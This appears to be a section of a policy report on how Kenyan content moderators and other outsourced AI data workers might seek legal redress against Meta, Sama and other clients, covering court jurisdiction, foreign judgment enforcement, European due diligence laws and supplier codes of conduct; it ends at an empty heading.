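A vote at the ILO does not change any country's law. Each member government must submit a new convention to its parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, but it need not ratify it. A state that ratifies must bring its law into line with the convention and report to the ILO on its progress.

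C193 bound no state when the conference adopted it. The ILO registered 13 ratifications during the conference, but they were all for older conventions. ILO conventions usually come into force a year after the second ratification, and on that timetable C193 could not bind any state before June 2027.

Ratifying C193 may achieve little on its own. The ILO's Labour Inspection Convention requires countries to have enough inspectors to do the job effectively. Kenya ratified it in 1964 and still has too few. If Kenya ratified C193, the same small inspectorate would have to enforce it against companies that are harder to find than factories.

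C193 may not cover workers at outsourcing firms. It applies to digital labour platforms, and a company that hires people on employment contracts to work in an office is not one in the usual sense. Grace, who worked nights for Sama, could argue that Meta was the platform and Sama its intermediary, because Meta's software gave her tasks and tracked her output much as a platform does. Meta could answer that it used the software to run an outsourced service, and that Sama found and employed the workers. Unless national law settles that question in her favour, a moderator like Grace would have to rely on ordinary labour law, while someone who did the same job through Appen could use C193.

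## Which country's courts can hear a claim

A moderator in Nairobi may need to claim against her employer's client, such as Meta, if the employer has no money or had little control over the work. She must find a court that can hear her case, and then collect from a company that is run from California and keeps most of its assets outside Kenya.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

News reports that Meta "can be sued in Kenya" answer only part of the problem. A claim across borders raises four separate questions:

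| Question | What it decides | For a Nairobi moderator suing Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Whether the court has power over the defendant | Meta denies doing business in Kenya; the moderators reply that it ran their work there |
| Service | Whether the defendant has formally received the court papers | The court must give permission to deliver them abroad |
| Applicable law | Which country's rules decide who is right | Probably Kenyan law, since she did the work there |
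| Enforcement | Whether the winner can collect the money | A court in California or Ireland would probably have to help |

A court in one country can decide a claim under another country's law. An English court, for instance, can hear a claim about pollution in Zambia and apply Zambian law.

A court that accepts jurisdiction has decided only that it may hear the claim. It has yet to decide whether the defendant did anything wrong, so Meta could still win at trial after losing every argument over jurisdiction.

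### Daniel Motaung's case

Daniel Motaung moved from South Africa to Nairobi in 2019 to moderate Facebook posts for Sama for KSh 60,000 a month. He tried to form a union, and Sama dismissed him soon afterwards. The company said he had bullied and coerced colleagues. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta's American and Irish companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* lists what he sought for himself and other moderators: compensation, the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own staff, protection for unions, and an independent human rights audit of Sama's office.

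Meta asked the court to remove it from the case. Its lawyers argued that both Meta companies were foreign and did not trade in Kenya, and that the Kenyan constitution did not apply to them. Motaung replied that Meta earned advertising revenue and paid tax in Kenya, and had supervised his work there.

On 6 February 2023, Judge Jacob Gakeri of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court refused Meta's request to be removed from *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023), because its relationship with Sama was a matter for trial. But he agreed with much of Meta's argument. He held that Motaung had to prove that Meta did business in Kenya, and that printouts from the internet were not enough. Motaung had also failed to ask permission to serve Meta abroad. Gakeri was therefore "not satisfied" that the court had yet gained jurisdiction over Meta, and he gave Motaung another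 chance to serve the papers.

The judge, Gakeri, recorded the argument that Meta had extensive operations in Kenya but did not accept it, although Nothias writes that these operations helped convince him. Gakeri looked instead for proof that Meta had registered as a foreign company, as Kenyan law requires of foreign companies that trade there. This is a poor test of whether a company does business in a country, because it favours companies that trade without registering.

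In January 2024, 20 months after Motaung filed his claim, Gakeri gave permission to serve Meta in the United States and Ireland. Motaung's lawyers then sent the papers by courier and email.

### The dismissed moderators' case

In March 2023 moderators sued over Sama's plan to make 260 of them redundant, and the number suing grew to about 185. They alleged that the companies were retaliating for Motaung's lawsuit, and that Majorel, the new contractor, had agreed not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. This time the lawyers immediately asked for permission to serve Meta abroad, and the court granted it on the day they filed.

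Meta again objected that it was a foreign company. In *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), Judge Nduma Nderi of the Employment and Labour Relations Court rejected this objection on 20 April, ten weeks after Gakeri's ruling. The judge reasoned that the alleged violations had taken place in Kenya, whether in an office or in software, so a Kenyan court that ruled on them would not be applying its law abroad. The moderators also did not need a written contract with Meta to claim that it had violated their rights while it controlled their work.

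Nderi then went on leave, and Judge Ongaya took over the moderators' request for temporary protection. In his ruling of 2 June, which provisionally named Meta as the main employer, he ordered Meta and Sama, until the trial, to:

- stop the redundancies and extend any contracts that were about to expire;
- provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care in place of "wellness counselling";
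- sort out the immigration status of foreign moderators and protect them from deportation.

He also barred Meta from hiring replacements through Majorel for eastern and southern Africa unless it kept the existing moderators in work. Majorel later told the Court of Appeal that the orders had forced it to make more than 200 of its own staff redundant.

In August 2023 the two sides agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice. They had 21 days to settle, but the talks collapsed in October, according to The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*. Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, accused the companies of using the mediation to buy time. The talks were confidential, so the accusation is hard to check. The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt, or punish it for disobeying an order, but the court refused in December.

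### Two appeal judgments on one day

On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled for the moderators on jurisdiction and against them on the temporary orders.

In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the Kenya Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases. It held that several of Meta's objections depended on disputed facts, including whether Meta ran a virtual business that reached Kenya and whether it had employed the moderators. A court could settle these only at a full hearing, and Meta had not supported its objections with sworn evidence. The judges did not find that Meta does business in Kenya, so the company can still contest the point at trial.

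When the same judges set aside Ongaya's ruling, all his temporary orders ended. On psychiatric care, they held that the cause of the moderators' illnesses was still in dispute, and that a court should order a party to act before trial only in special circumstances (judgment published on Kenya Law). Sama's lawyer had told them that the moderators had produced only one medical report, for insomnia. The psychiatric reports on more than 140 moderators reached the court three months later.

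The judges' caution about disputed facts thus kept Meta in the case but left the moderators without court-ordered treatment while they waited.

Kenya's Supreme Court can hear a further appeal if a case involves the constitution, or if a court certifies that it raises a matter of general public importance. In his April 2023 ruling, Nderi complained that uncertainty about the labour court's powers led to a challenge at the start of almost every case, and said it was time for the Supreme Court to settle what those powers were.

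Both cases returned to Nderi, who was due to give rulings on 12 February 2026. The court postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to Capital News' *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). By then Motaung had been waiting almost four years, and neither case had gone to trial. The moderators considered asking the chief justice to intervene. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre still lists Motaung's case as ongoing, with the postponement as the latest step.

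The amount of money at stake is also unclear. An Associated Press report, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya* (2024), put the dismissed moderators' claim at $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the moderators wanted KSh 1 million each, about $7,750, or $1.4 million for 185 people. The moderators seek damages under several headings in their petition, so his figure may be incomplete. But the $1.6 billion figure may come from another lawsuit against Meta, over hate speech in Ethiopia, in which Nothias reports a request for a fund of 1.6 billion.

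### The 2026 claim

*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that thirty more former Sama workers have sued Meta and Sama. They labelled images, audio and video for Meta's AI, including recordings from its camera glasses. One of them, identified in court papers as MAE, says his tasks were sexual from the first day and included material showing children. He alleges that when he protested, managers gave him a secrecy agreement to sign. Sama dismissed him on 30 April 2026.

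The workers want the court to cancel the secrecy agreements and award them KSh 3.6 billion, or KSh 100 million (about $775,000) each. These figures do not match, since 30 people at that rate would receive KSh 3 billion. In the older moderators' case, Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say professionals looked after moderators' mental health.

MAE also says the data was stored on servers in Frankfurt, and he believes this was meant to leave workers without a legal remedy. By Nderi's reasoning, the servers' location should matter little because the workers were in Kenya. Sama is now in liquidation, so Meta may be the only defendant from which the workers could collect any money.

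### How much presence is enough

Meta is reasonably concerned about being sued wherever people use its products. If having users were enough to give a country's courts jurisdiction, a small website could face lawsuits in every country. Mutemi responded by citing a 2017 Australian judgment against Valve, an American video game company. The court found that Valve carried on business in Australia because it had many customers there and earned significant revenue from them.

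The moderators can rely on a narrower rule, under which a company that arranges for work to be done in a country can expect disputes about that work in the local courts. Their claims come from work they did in Nairobi, using Meta's software, at a centre that moderated Facebook for the region. The rule would not cover a company whose only link to Kenya is a website with a few readers there.

Kenya's High Court relied on a similar connection in the Ethiopian case (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Meta argued that Facebook's terms of service required the claimants to sue in a US court. The High Court held that it had jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed the case. The moderators have a stronger argument for jurisdiction because they are suing over what happened at the centre itself. Motaung's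 employment contract also specified Kenyan law and courts, although Meta did not sign it.

Sama stopped moderating for Meta three months after the Ethiopian claimants sued. If jurisdiction depends on a centre being open on the day of filing, a client could weaken other workers' later claims by moving the work. Nderi's approach avoids this problem by basing jurisdiction on where the alleged violations took place.

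### Suing at headquarters: England

A worker can avoid much of this argument by suing a client in the client's home country, where the courts have power over it and can seize its assets. In England such claims usually allege negligence, so the worker has to show that the company owed her a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps not to injure her) and that it failed to take those steps.

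The modern test comes from two UK Supreme Court decisions about parent companies. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers blamed a copper mine for polluting their water and sued the mining company's English parent. The court held that a parent's duty depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the operations that caused the harm, and that owning the subsidiary is not enough by itself.

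In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), which concerned oil spills in Nigeria, the court held that group-wide policies could help create a duty. It also criticised the lower courts for in effect holding a trial before Shell had disclosed its internal documents, much as Kenya's Court of Appeal later criticised Ongaya. Neither decision found the parent liable, but both allowed the claims to continue. Vedanta later settled without admitting liability.

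A case against Dyson, which makes vacuum cleaners, is closer to how data work is outsourced because Dyson did not own the factories. Migrant workers from Nepal and Bangladesh alleged that they suffered forced labour at a Malaysian supplier. They sued two English Dyson companies and a Malaysian one for negligence and for profiting from the abuse. Dyson denied liability and argued that the case belonged in Malaysia.

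English courts can decline to hear a claim if another country is clearly the more suitable place for it. The High Court did this in 2023, but in December 2024 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision and let the workers sue in England. The main defendants were English, and many of the decisions the workers complained about were made in England. The workers would also have found it harder to pay for a case in Malaysia. A similar concern had helped the villagers in *Vedanta*, who had little prospect of funding a large lawsuit in Zambia.

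An English client that set a Nairobi moderator's pace and chose what she watched could face the same kind of claim. She might have better evidence of control than a factory worker, because the client's software would have recorded each task. She would still need to prove that the client owed her a duty of care and that the work caused her illness. The court would probably apply Kenyan law, including its time limits and rules on damages. Kenyan negligence law developed from English law, so the reasoning in *Vedanta* would be persuasive, though not binding.

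Meta's Irish subsidiary is a defendant in the Kenyan cases and could also face a claim in Dublin. Under European Union rules, Irish courts have jurisdiction over companies based in Ireland and cannot refuse a case merely because Kenya would be more convenient. However, an Irish court could pause a claim if a Kenyan court was already hearing the same dispute.

### Suing at headquarters: the United States

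American courts have jurisdiction over companies based in the United States. It is harder to find an American law that covers what happened abroad, because courts presume that federal statutes apply only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

For decades, foreign victims of serious abuses used the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US federal court over certain violations of international law. In *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), six Malians who said that traffickers had enslaved them as children on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast sued two companies that bought from such farms. They argued that the companies had made the important decisions in the United States, but the Supreme Court held that general corporate decision-making there was not enough to sue under the statute.

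*Cisco v. Doe*, which the Supreme Court agreed to hear in 2026, raised the further question of whether the statute allows claims against a company for helping others commit abuses. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement accused Cisco of helping China build a surveillance system used to persecute them. Whatever the answer, data workers would have trouble bringing claims under the statute, because they would have to overcome the limits set in *Nestlé* and because low pay or poor counselling is not the kind of violation the statute covers.

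A US federal law against trafficking lets victims of forced labour sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a "venture" that uses it. Congolese families whose children died or were injured mining cobalt used this law to sue Apple, Google, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla. In *Doe v. Apple* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the claim, holding that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies partners in a venture with the suppliers.

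A client in data work often has a closer relationship with its contractor than Apple had with a Congolese mine. Meta knew which contractor it was using, provided the software and received the work directly. That would help moderators show a shared venture, but they would still have to prove forced labour. Motaung alleges that misleading job advertisements brought workers to Nairobi. A moderator who knew what the job involved and could leave would have a much weaker claim, however badly the work affected her.

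Moderators could instead sue for negligence in a California court, possibly under Kenyan law. Meta would probably ask the judge to send the case to Kenya, where the witnesses and medical records are. Californian judges can do this, but they normally first make sure that the other country's courts can hear the claim, and they may require the defendant to accept those courts' jurisdiction. In that case, Meta would have to drop the objection to Kenyan jurisdiction that it has been making in Nairobi since 2022.

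### Collecting a Kenyan award in California

If the dismissed moderators won KSh 185 million (about $1.4 million) from Meta at trial, they could first try to collect it from the company's assets in Kenya, such as debts owed by local advertisers. If those assets were too small and Meta refused to pay, they would have to ask a court in California to enforce the judgment.

A Kenyan judgment is not automatically enforceable in California. The moderators would have to bring a new case under California's Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act, normally within ten years. They would need to show that the judgment awarded a sum of money and was final and enforceable in Kenya. If Meta was still appealing, the Californian judge could pause the case until the appeal was decided.

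The Act does not cover fines or penalties. Compensation for lost wages or illness should qualify, but Meta might contest any part of the award meant to punish it. California does not require Kenya to enforce American judgments in return.

The Californian court would not retry the case, so Meta could not reargue whether Sama was the only employer. To block recognition, Meta would have to prove one of the Act's grounds for refusal. A judge must refuse to recognise a judgment if the foreign legal system does not provide impartial courts and fair procedures, or if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant. A judge may also refuse on other grounds, such as fraud, late notice of the case or a serious conflict with public policy.

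Meta would most likely argue that the Kenyan court lacked jurisdiction, as it did at the start of the Nairobi case. Under the Act, a foreign court has jurisdiction if the defendant had a business office in that country and the claim arose from business done there. Meta would say that the office belonged to Sama. The moderators could reply that Sama ran it for Meta, or that Meta deliberately directed their work in Kenya, which may be enough under general American principles of jurisdiction.

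Under the Act, courts also accept a foreign court's jurisdiction if the defendant voluntarily took part in the case, but not if it appeared only to contest jurisdiction. This helps explain why Meta filed its papers in Kenya "under protest". The more fully it defends itself at the Kenyan trial, the harder it will be to argue in California that it never accepted the court's authority. But if it stays away, it risks losing without a hearing on the facts. Irish courts, which are generally stricter about a foreign court's jurisdiction, would examine the same point if the moderators pursued Meta's company in Dublin.

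If the Californian court recognised the award, the moderators could collect it like any local judgment, including from Meta's bank accounts. An order for psychiatric care would be harder to enforce because the Act covers only awards of money. The moderators would do better to ask the Kenyan court for enough money to pay for their treatment.

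## Laws in headquarters countries that reach suppliers abroad

Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over harm he said had already happened, and four years later no court had tried his case. Due diligence laws are meant to work earlier, by requiring a client to look for harm among its contractors and act on what it finds. An authority or court in the client's country can enforce that duty without deciding who employed the workers.

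### Causing, contributing to and being linked to harm

Due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding, preventing and repairing harm to people in its operations and supply chain. This meaning comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, a company assesses how its business affects people, acts on the findings, checks whether the action worked and reports the results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, takes the same approach in its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which governments adopted in 1976 and last updated in 2023.

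Neither document is legally binding on companies. Both extend to business partners across the full value chain, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Will the EU turn a blind eye to human rights impacts*, so a client's responsibility does not stop at the contractor that signed its contract. What the client should do depends on its part in the harm:

| Client's part | Example in data work | What the client should do |
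|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Its own software sends a moderator violent videos all day without a pause | Stop and repair the harm |
| Contributes to it | It sets a deadline that the contractor can meet only through unpaid overtime | Stop contributing, help repair the harm and press the contractor to change |
| Is directly linked to it | It pays a fair price, but the contractor underpays its staff | Press the contractor to change, with no duty to pay for the repair |

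Under OECD guidance, a client contributes to a harm if it substantially facilitates the harm or gives the contractor an incentive to cause it. Under the same contract, a client can contribute to one harm and be only linked to another. OpenAI's contract price of $12.50 an hour left Sama room to pay its labellers more, which suggests that OpenAI was only linked to the low wages. But OpenAI chose the passages about sexual abuse that the labellers had to read, so it is much easier to argue that it contributed to any trauma.

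A company can also move between these categories over time. John Ruggie, who drafted the Guiding Principles, regarded the categories as points on a continuum. A client that knows about a contractor's unpaid overtime for years and does nothing may come to contribute to it.

### Four national laws

Several European countries have turned parts of this approach into binding law:

| Law | Who is covered | How far down the chain | Who enforces it | What a worker abroad can obtain |
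|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, vigilance law (2017) | French companies with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, including subsidiaries | Subsidiaries, and contractors with an established commercial relationship | Courts, usually after a union or campaign group brings a case | A court order to improve the company's plan, or damages if she proves that its failure injured her |
| Germany, supply chain act (2023) | Companies with 1,000 employees in Germany | Direct suppliers, and indirect ones once there are signs of a violation | A federal agency, BAFA | An investigation, but no new right to damages |
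| Norway, Transparency Act (2022) | Companies above modest size limits, including foreign ones taxed in Norway | The whole chain | The consumer authority | A written answer to her questions |
| United Kingdom, Modern Slavery Act (2015) | Companies with £36 million in turnover that do business in the UK | The whole chain, but only for slavery and trafficking | The government, through the courts | Nothing directly |

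The French law requires a company to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" that maps risks to people and explains how the company will prevent them. If the plan is inadequate, a union can give formal notice and, three months later, ask a Paris court to intervene. One union did this over undocumented workers at subcontractors of La Poste, the French postal company. In December 2023 the court ordered La Poste to map its risks properly and assess its subcontractors against them, but declined to impose the specific measures the union wanted. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025.

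GIZ adds that the French law was designed for parent companies and their subsidiaries, and is hard to apply through several layers of intermediaries. The client's plan may not cover a labeller hired by a contractor's subcontractor.

On paper, Germany's law is the most useful for data work. It requires companies to act when a supplier pays less than the local minimum wage or breaks local safety law. The safety failures it lists include a lack of measures against excessive mental fatigue caused by badly organised hours and breaks, which many moderators complain of. According to GIZ, the maximum fine is €8 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover.

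The German Supply Chain Act remains in force, but the government has largely stopped enforcing it. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to weaken it. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* removes the duty to report but keeps the duty to document. The basic due diligence duties would stay, according to *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act* by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK).

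That month, before parliament had voted, the economics ministry told BAFA to pursue only "serious" violations, and in November BAFA switched off its online reporting form, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). By August 2026 the supply chain department had filled 83 of its 101 planned posts, and only 38 people worked on supply chain control. Two people ran the department's eight units. The ministry confirmed the staffing figures to the broadcaster ZDF, according to ZDFheute's investigation *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*.

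The governing coalition agreed in July 2026 to apply the act only to companies that meet the new EU thresholds. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) reports that this would leave about 150 companies covered. In December the government was still working on the change, according to *Lieferkettengesetz* (Koch, 2026).

Norway's law gives workers less power but is far easier to use. Anyone can write to a covered company and ask how it deals with harm to workers in its supply chain, and the company must normally reply within three weeks. The law covers services as well as goods, so a union in Nairobi could ask a Norwegian bank what it knows about the people who trained the chatbot it bought. The union would most need figures on pay per task, rejection rates and hours of exposure to violent material, but GIZ notes that the bank does not have to disclose them.

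The British law requires even less. A company must publish a yearly statement of the steps it has taken against slavery and trafficking in its supply chain, or state that it has taken none. The law does not cover low wages or trauma unless they are part of forced labour. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but by 2025 it had never done so.

### Union action against Teleperformance

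Teleperformance, which took over Meta's African moderation contractor, is based in Paris and is large enough for the French law to apply. In July 2019 UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, and the French legal campaign group Sherpa gave it formal notice that its vigilance plan was inadequate. They were concerned about workers' rights, including the right to organise, in countries such as Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines.

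UNI and French unions then filed a complaint under the OECD Guidelines in April 2020. Each of the roughly 50 governments that have accepted the Guidelines must maintain a National Contact Point, an office that receives complaints about companies. The contact point decides whether a complaint merits attention, offers to mediate and usually publishes a final statement. It cannot order a company to take part or to pay anyone.

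The Teleperformance complaint covered ten countries. It alleged that workplaces were unsafe during the pandemic and that people who complained faced retaliation. In 2021 the French contact point recommended that the company strengthen its due diligence on freedom of association and collective bargaining, and consult workers' representatives more. Teleperformance signed a global agreement with UNI the following year.

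Neither procedure produced compensation, and no court ruled on the vigilance notice. They may still have helped persuade Teleperformance to negotiate, although it was also under pressure from a government investigation in Colombia and a sharp fall in its share price shortly before the agreement. Both procedures applied to a French contractor, but the clients that bought its moderation were mostly American or Chinese, and French law put no duty on them.

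### The EU directive after the 2026 cuts

The European Union adopted a common due diligence law in 2024 and cut it back before any company had to comply. The amended text is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It covers two groups of companies:

- EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover;
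- companies from outside the EU with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside it, however few people they employ.

The directive also covers a parent company if its group as a whole passes the threshold. The company or group must pass it for two financial years in a row. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to put the directive into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029.

The employee test makes the directive stricter for some American AI developers than for European ones. The directive would not cover an EU developer with 2,000 employees, however much data work it bought in Kenya, but it would cover an American competitor of the same size that sold enough in Europe. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all earn far more than €1.5 billion there. Teleperformance, a contractor, is easily large enough to be covered, but most labelling firms are not.

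On a plain reading, the directive covers data labelling and content moderation that a company buys from suppliers. A covered company must examine its own operations, its subsidiaries and the business partners in its "chain of activities". Upstream, this chain includes partners' activities "related to the production of goods or the provision of services", among them "the development of the product or the service". Labelling passages so that OpenAI can build a filter for ChatGPT is part of developing a service, and reviewing posts so that Meta can run Facebook relates to providing one.

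The definition mostly lists physical activities, such as extraction, transport and the storage of raw materials, but the list is not exhaustive because the word "including" introduces it. A client would therefore have a weak argument that the work is excluded because it is not physical. Adding a middleman would not take the work out of the chain either, since the definition of a business partner covers indirect partners. No court has yet interpreted the definition.

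The rights the directive protects suit data work well. Its annex names a living wage for employees, safe and healthy working conditions, reasonable limits on hours and the right to form a union. It also includes an "adequate living income" for people classed as self-employed, whom GIZ criticises supply chain laws for ignoring. An Outlier worker would not have to prove that she was an employee before Scale's clients had to consider her income. The annex does not mention mental health separately, so a moderator would have to rely on the right to healthy working conditions.

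### Whether OpenAI would be covered

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The EU share of revenue that would bring it under the directive is:

required EU share = €1.5 billion × dollars per euro ÷ total revenue

At an assumed rate of $1.17 to the euro, the threshold is about $1.76 billion, or 3.5 per cent of $50 billion. The EU makes up roughly a sixth of the world economy, so OpenAI would have to sell unusually little there to stay below that share.

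Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, but the directive counts turnover in completed financial years. For non-EU companies it uses the financial year before the last one, so the years that matter in July 2029 are probably 2026 and 2027. If OpenAI's turnover in one of those years were only $30 billion, the required EU share would rise to just under 6 per cent. Even that would be a low share for a company with customers all over Europe.

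### What a moderator in Nairobi could obtain

Suppose that in 2030 a moderator like Grace works at a pace set by Meta's software, and the contractor's only response to her distress is group counselling. She or her union could complain to Meta, which must have a complaints procedure and keep her identity confidential. If the complaint is well founded, the harm counts as identified and Meta must act.

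She could also take her case directly to a supervisory authority in any EU country, which would forward it to the one responsible for Meta. That authority could investigate, order Meta to change its conduct and impose a fine. Member states must set the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with OpenAI's turnover of $50 billion. The fine would go to the state, not to the moderators.

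The authority could order Meta to repair the harm "where appropriate". A company must provide a remedy if it caused the harm alone or jointly with a partner, but its help is voluntary if only the partner caused it. The 2024 directive's preamble treats a company as a joint cause when it substantially facilitates or encourages a partner's abuse, which is similar to contribution under the OECD Guidelines. Meta's control of the queue and the pace of work would therefore matter again, but nobody would have to prove that Meta was an employer.

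The directive might also affect the price a client pays its contractor. Its list of measures for preventing harm includes changes to a company's own "purchasing practices". Unlike a labour inspector in Nairobi, a European authority could find that a client's price was too low for the contractor to pay lawful wages and tell the client to change how it buys. The text requires such changes only "where relevant", so the effect would depend largely on how strict the authorities are.

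As a last resort, a client must suspend the work concerned if its contract allows this and suspension would not cause clearly greater harm. The 2024 version of the law would have required the client to end the relationship.

Compensation is the weakest part of the amended directive. The original version made companies liable throughout the EU if they breached their duties and injured someone. The amended version lets each member state decide whether a breach makes a company liable. States that allow claims must guarantee full compensation, give claimants at least five years to sue, and let courts order companies to hand over relevant evidence. The power to order evidence could help moderators in particular, since none of the companies in the Kenyan case showed the judge their outsourcing contracts.

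Two other changes make lawsuits harder. Member states no longer have to let unions or campaign groups sue on victims' behalf. They also no longer have to apply their own liability rules when foreign law governs the claim, so a court in Paris or Dublin might decide a Nairobi moderator's case under Kenyan law alone.

In GIZ's consultations in Africa and Asia, labour organisers and local policymakers often knew little about the directive, how it would be enforced or whether it applied to AI. This is a more basic obstacle, because workers cannot use a complaints procedure they have never heard of.

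### The argument over the cuts

To justify the change, the EU cites a report on European competitiveness in the preamble to the amending law, *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The report called due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". The EU also argues that the law works best if it concentrates on the largest companies, which have the most influence over their suppliers and the most money to spend on checks. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* estimates that the higher thresholds may exclude 70 per cent of the companies previously covered.

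Another aim was to reduce the number of questionnaires sent to small suppliers. A client now uses information it can reasonably obtain to identify high-risk areas, then examines only those areas in depth. It can ask a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it cannot reasonably get it elsewhere. A labelling firm with 300 staff and ten clients would benefit. Despite the limit, a client like Meta should have enough evidence, because it already holds detailed records of the moderators' work.

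Supporters of the cuts also warn that strict rules can hurt the workers they are meant to protect. The employer-funded German Economic Institute's information service, iwd, reports that Germany's imports of goods from developing countries fell by 22 per cent in 2023, the year the country's supply chain act took effect, and attributes the fall partly to the act. If a client responded to due diligence rules by leaving Kenya, the moderators there would lose their jobs.

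That is a real risk, but the import figure is weak evidence for it. Germany's total imports fell by about a tenth that year, as energy prices dropped and the economy stagnated. To isolate the law's effect, a researcher would have to compare companies just above and just below its size threshold. The figure also covers only goods, not services such as moderation.

Critics object most strongly to the loss of common liability rules. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argues that the 2024 text was already a compromise, and that a single EU-wide liability rule would have made the law clearer for companies as well as victims. The EU replies that countries have different legal traditions and should decide for themselves. In Germany, that decision may not favour victims. Koch reports that the campaign groups Germanwatch, Misereor and Oxfam want civil liability added to the German act so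 that foreign workers can claim damages more easily, but the government is trying to weaken the act.

For AI supply chains, the higher thresholds probably matter less than the change to liability. The largest buyers of data work are still covered, but a worker they injure is no longer guaranteed a claim in every member state.

Member states may go further than the directive for specific products, services or situations, but they cannot add general due diligence duties or special ones for an entire sector. A country could therefore try to set extra due diligence rules for companies that buy moderation of violent material, though probably not for the whole AI industry. The European Commission must review the directive by July 2031 and consider whether to return to the old threshold of 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, or to add high-risk sectors.

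### The gap in the United States

Most of the largest clients are American, but no US federal law requires companies in general to carry out due diligence on their suppliers. Since 2012, California has required large retailers and manufacturers to disclose their efforts against slavery. The law covers supply chains for physical goods, so a company that sells access to a chatbot has little to disclose under it.

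The strongest American tool is an import ban. The Tariff Act of 1930 bars goods made wholly or partly with forced labour, and customs officers can hold shipments at the port. Another law, in force since 2022, presumes that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. These rules can affect the chips and minerals in AI hardware, and they give an importer whose shipment is held an immediate reason to investigate its supplier.

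The US Tariff Act's ban on importing goods made with forced labour is hard to apply to labelled data, because nothing physical passes through customs when a worker in Nairobi enters a label in the client's software. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a US appeals court considered a company whose staff in Pakistan made digital models of teeth and sent them to Texas over the internet. The court held that "articles" in another part of the Act meant material things and did not include digital files. The forced labour ban's wording, "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise", is slightly different but fits data no better.

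From December 2027, the EU will have a similar ban, on selling as well as importing products made with forced labour. It too is aimed at products, not services. Even if these bans covered data, they would help few data workers, because forced labour means work that a person has not freely agreed to and does under threat of a penalty. Low pay or trauma alone does not meet that definition.

US government contracts are a partial exception. Federal rules forbid contractors and subcontractors from using forced labour or misleading recruitment, and they cover services as well as goods. An AI company that hired labellers abroad for a Pentagon project would have to follow these rules, but they would not protect people labelling data for its consumer chatbot.

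## Supplier codes of conduct

No general US law requires OpenAI or Meta to examine how contractors treat their workers, but each company can set rules for contractors when it buys their work. A supplier code is a client's written rules for its contractors, usually on labour, safety, the environment and business ethics. It can cover data labellers in any country, but normally only the client can enforce it.

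### How a code becomes binding

A client's code of conduct binds a contractor only if the contract between them refers to the code and makes compliance a term, which lawyers call incorporation. Microsoft (2024) describes its code as a contractual requirement, gives suppliers 30 days to comply with a new version, and requires a representative of each supplier to acknowledge the code every year. Most clients keep their contracts confidential, so outsiders often cannot check whether a published code is part of them.

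Supplier codes usually require contractors to pass the rules on to their subcontractors. Suppose OpenAI hires a firm in Manila, which subcontracts some of the labelling to a company in Cebu. Under the code that OpenAI (2026) updated on 15 October, the Manila firm must vet the Cebu company, tell it which rules apply and monitor it. OpenAI has no contract with the Cebu company, so if labellers there go unpaid, OpenAI has to put pressure on the Manila firm.

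Codes also give the client the right to check compliance. Google can demand records or start an audit, and may end the relationship if records are falsified. When auditors find a breach, the contractor normally writes a correction plan that states the cause, the fix and a deadline. Meta (2026) reviews such plans from its hardware suppliers and may order another audit before closing the case.

A client's last resort is to end the supplier's contract. In a 2022 version of its standards, Amazon said it would consider dropping a supplier that refused an assessment, refused to change, made too little progress or falsified records. Ending the contract punishes the supplier, but its workers can also lose their jobs, so they take a risk by reporting a breach even if the client believes them.

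### What the AI companies require

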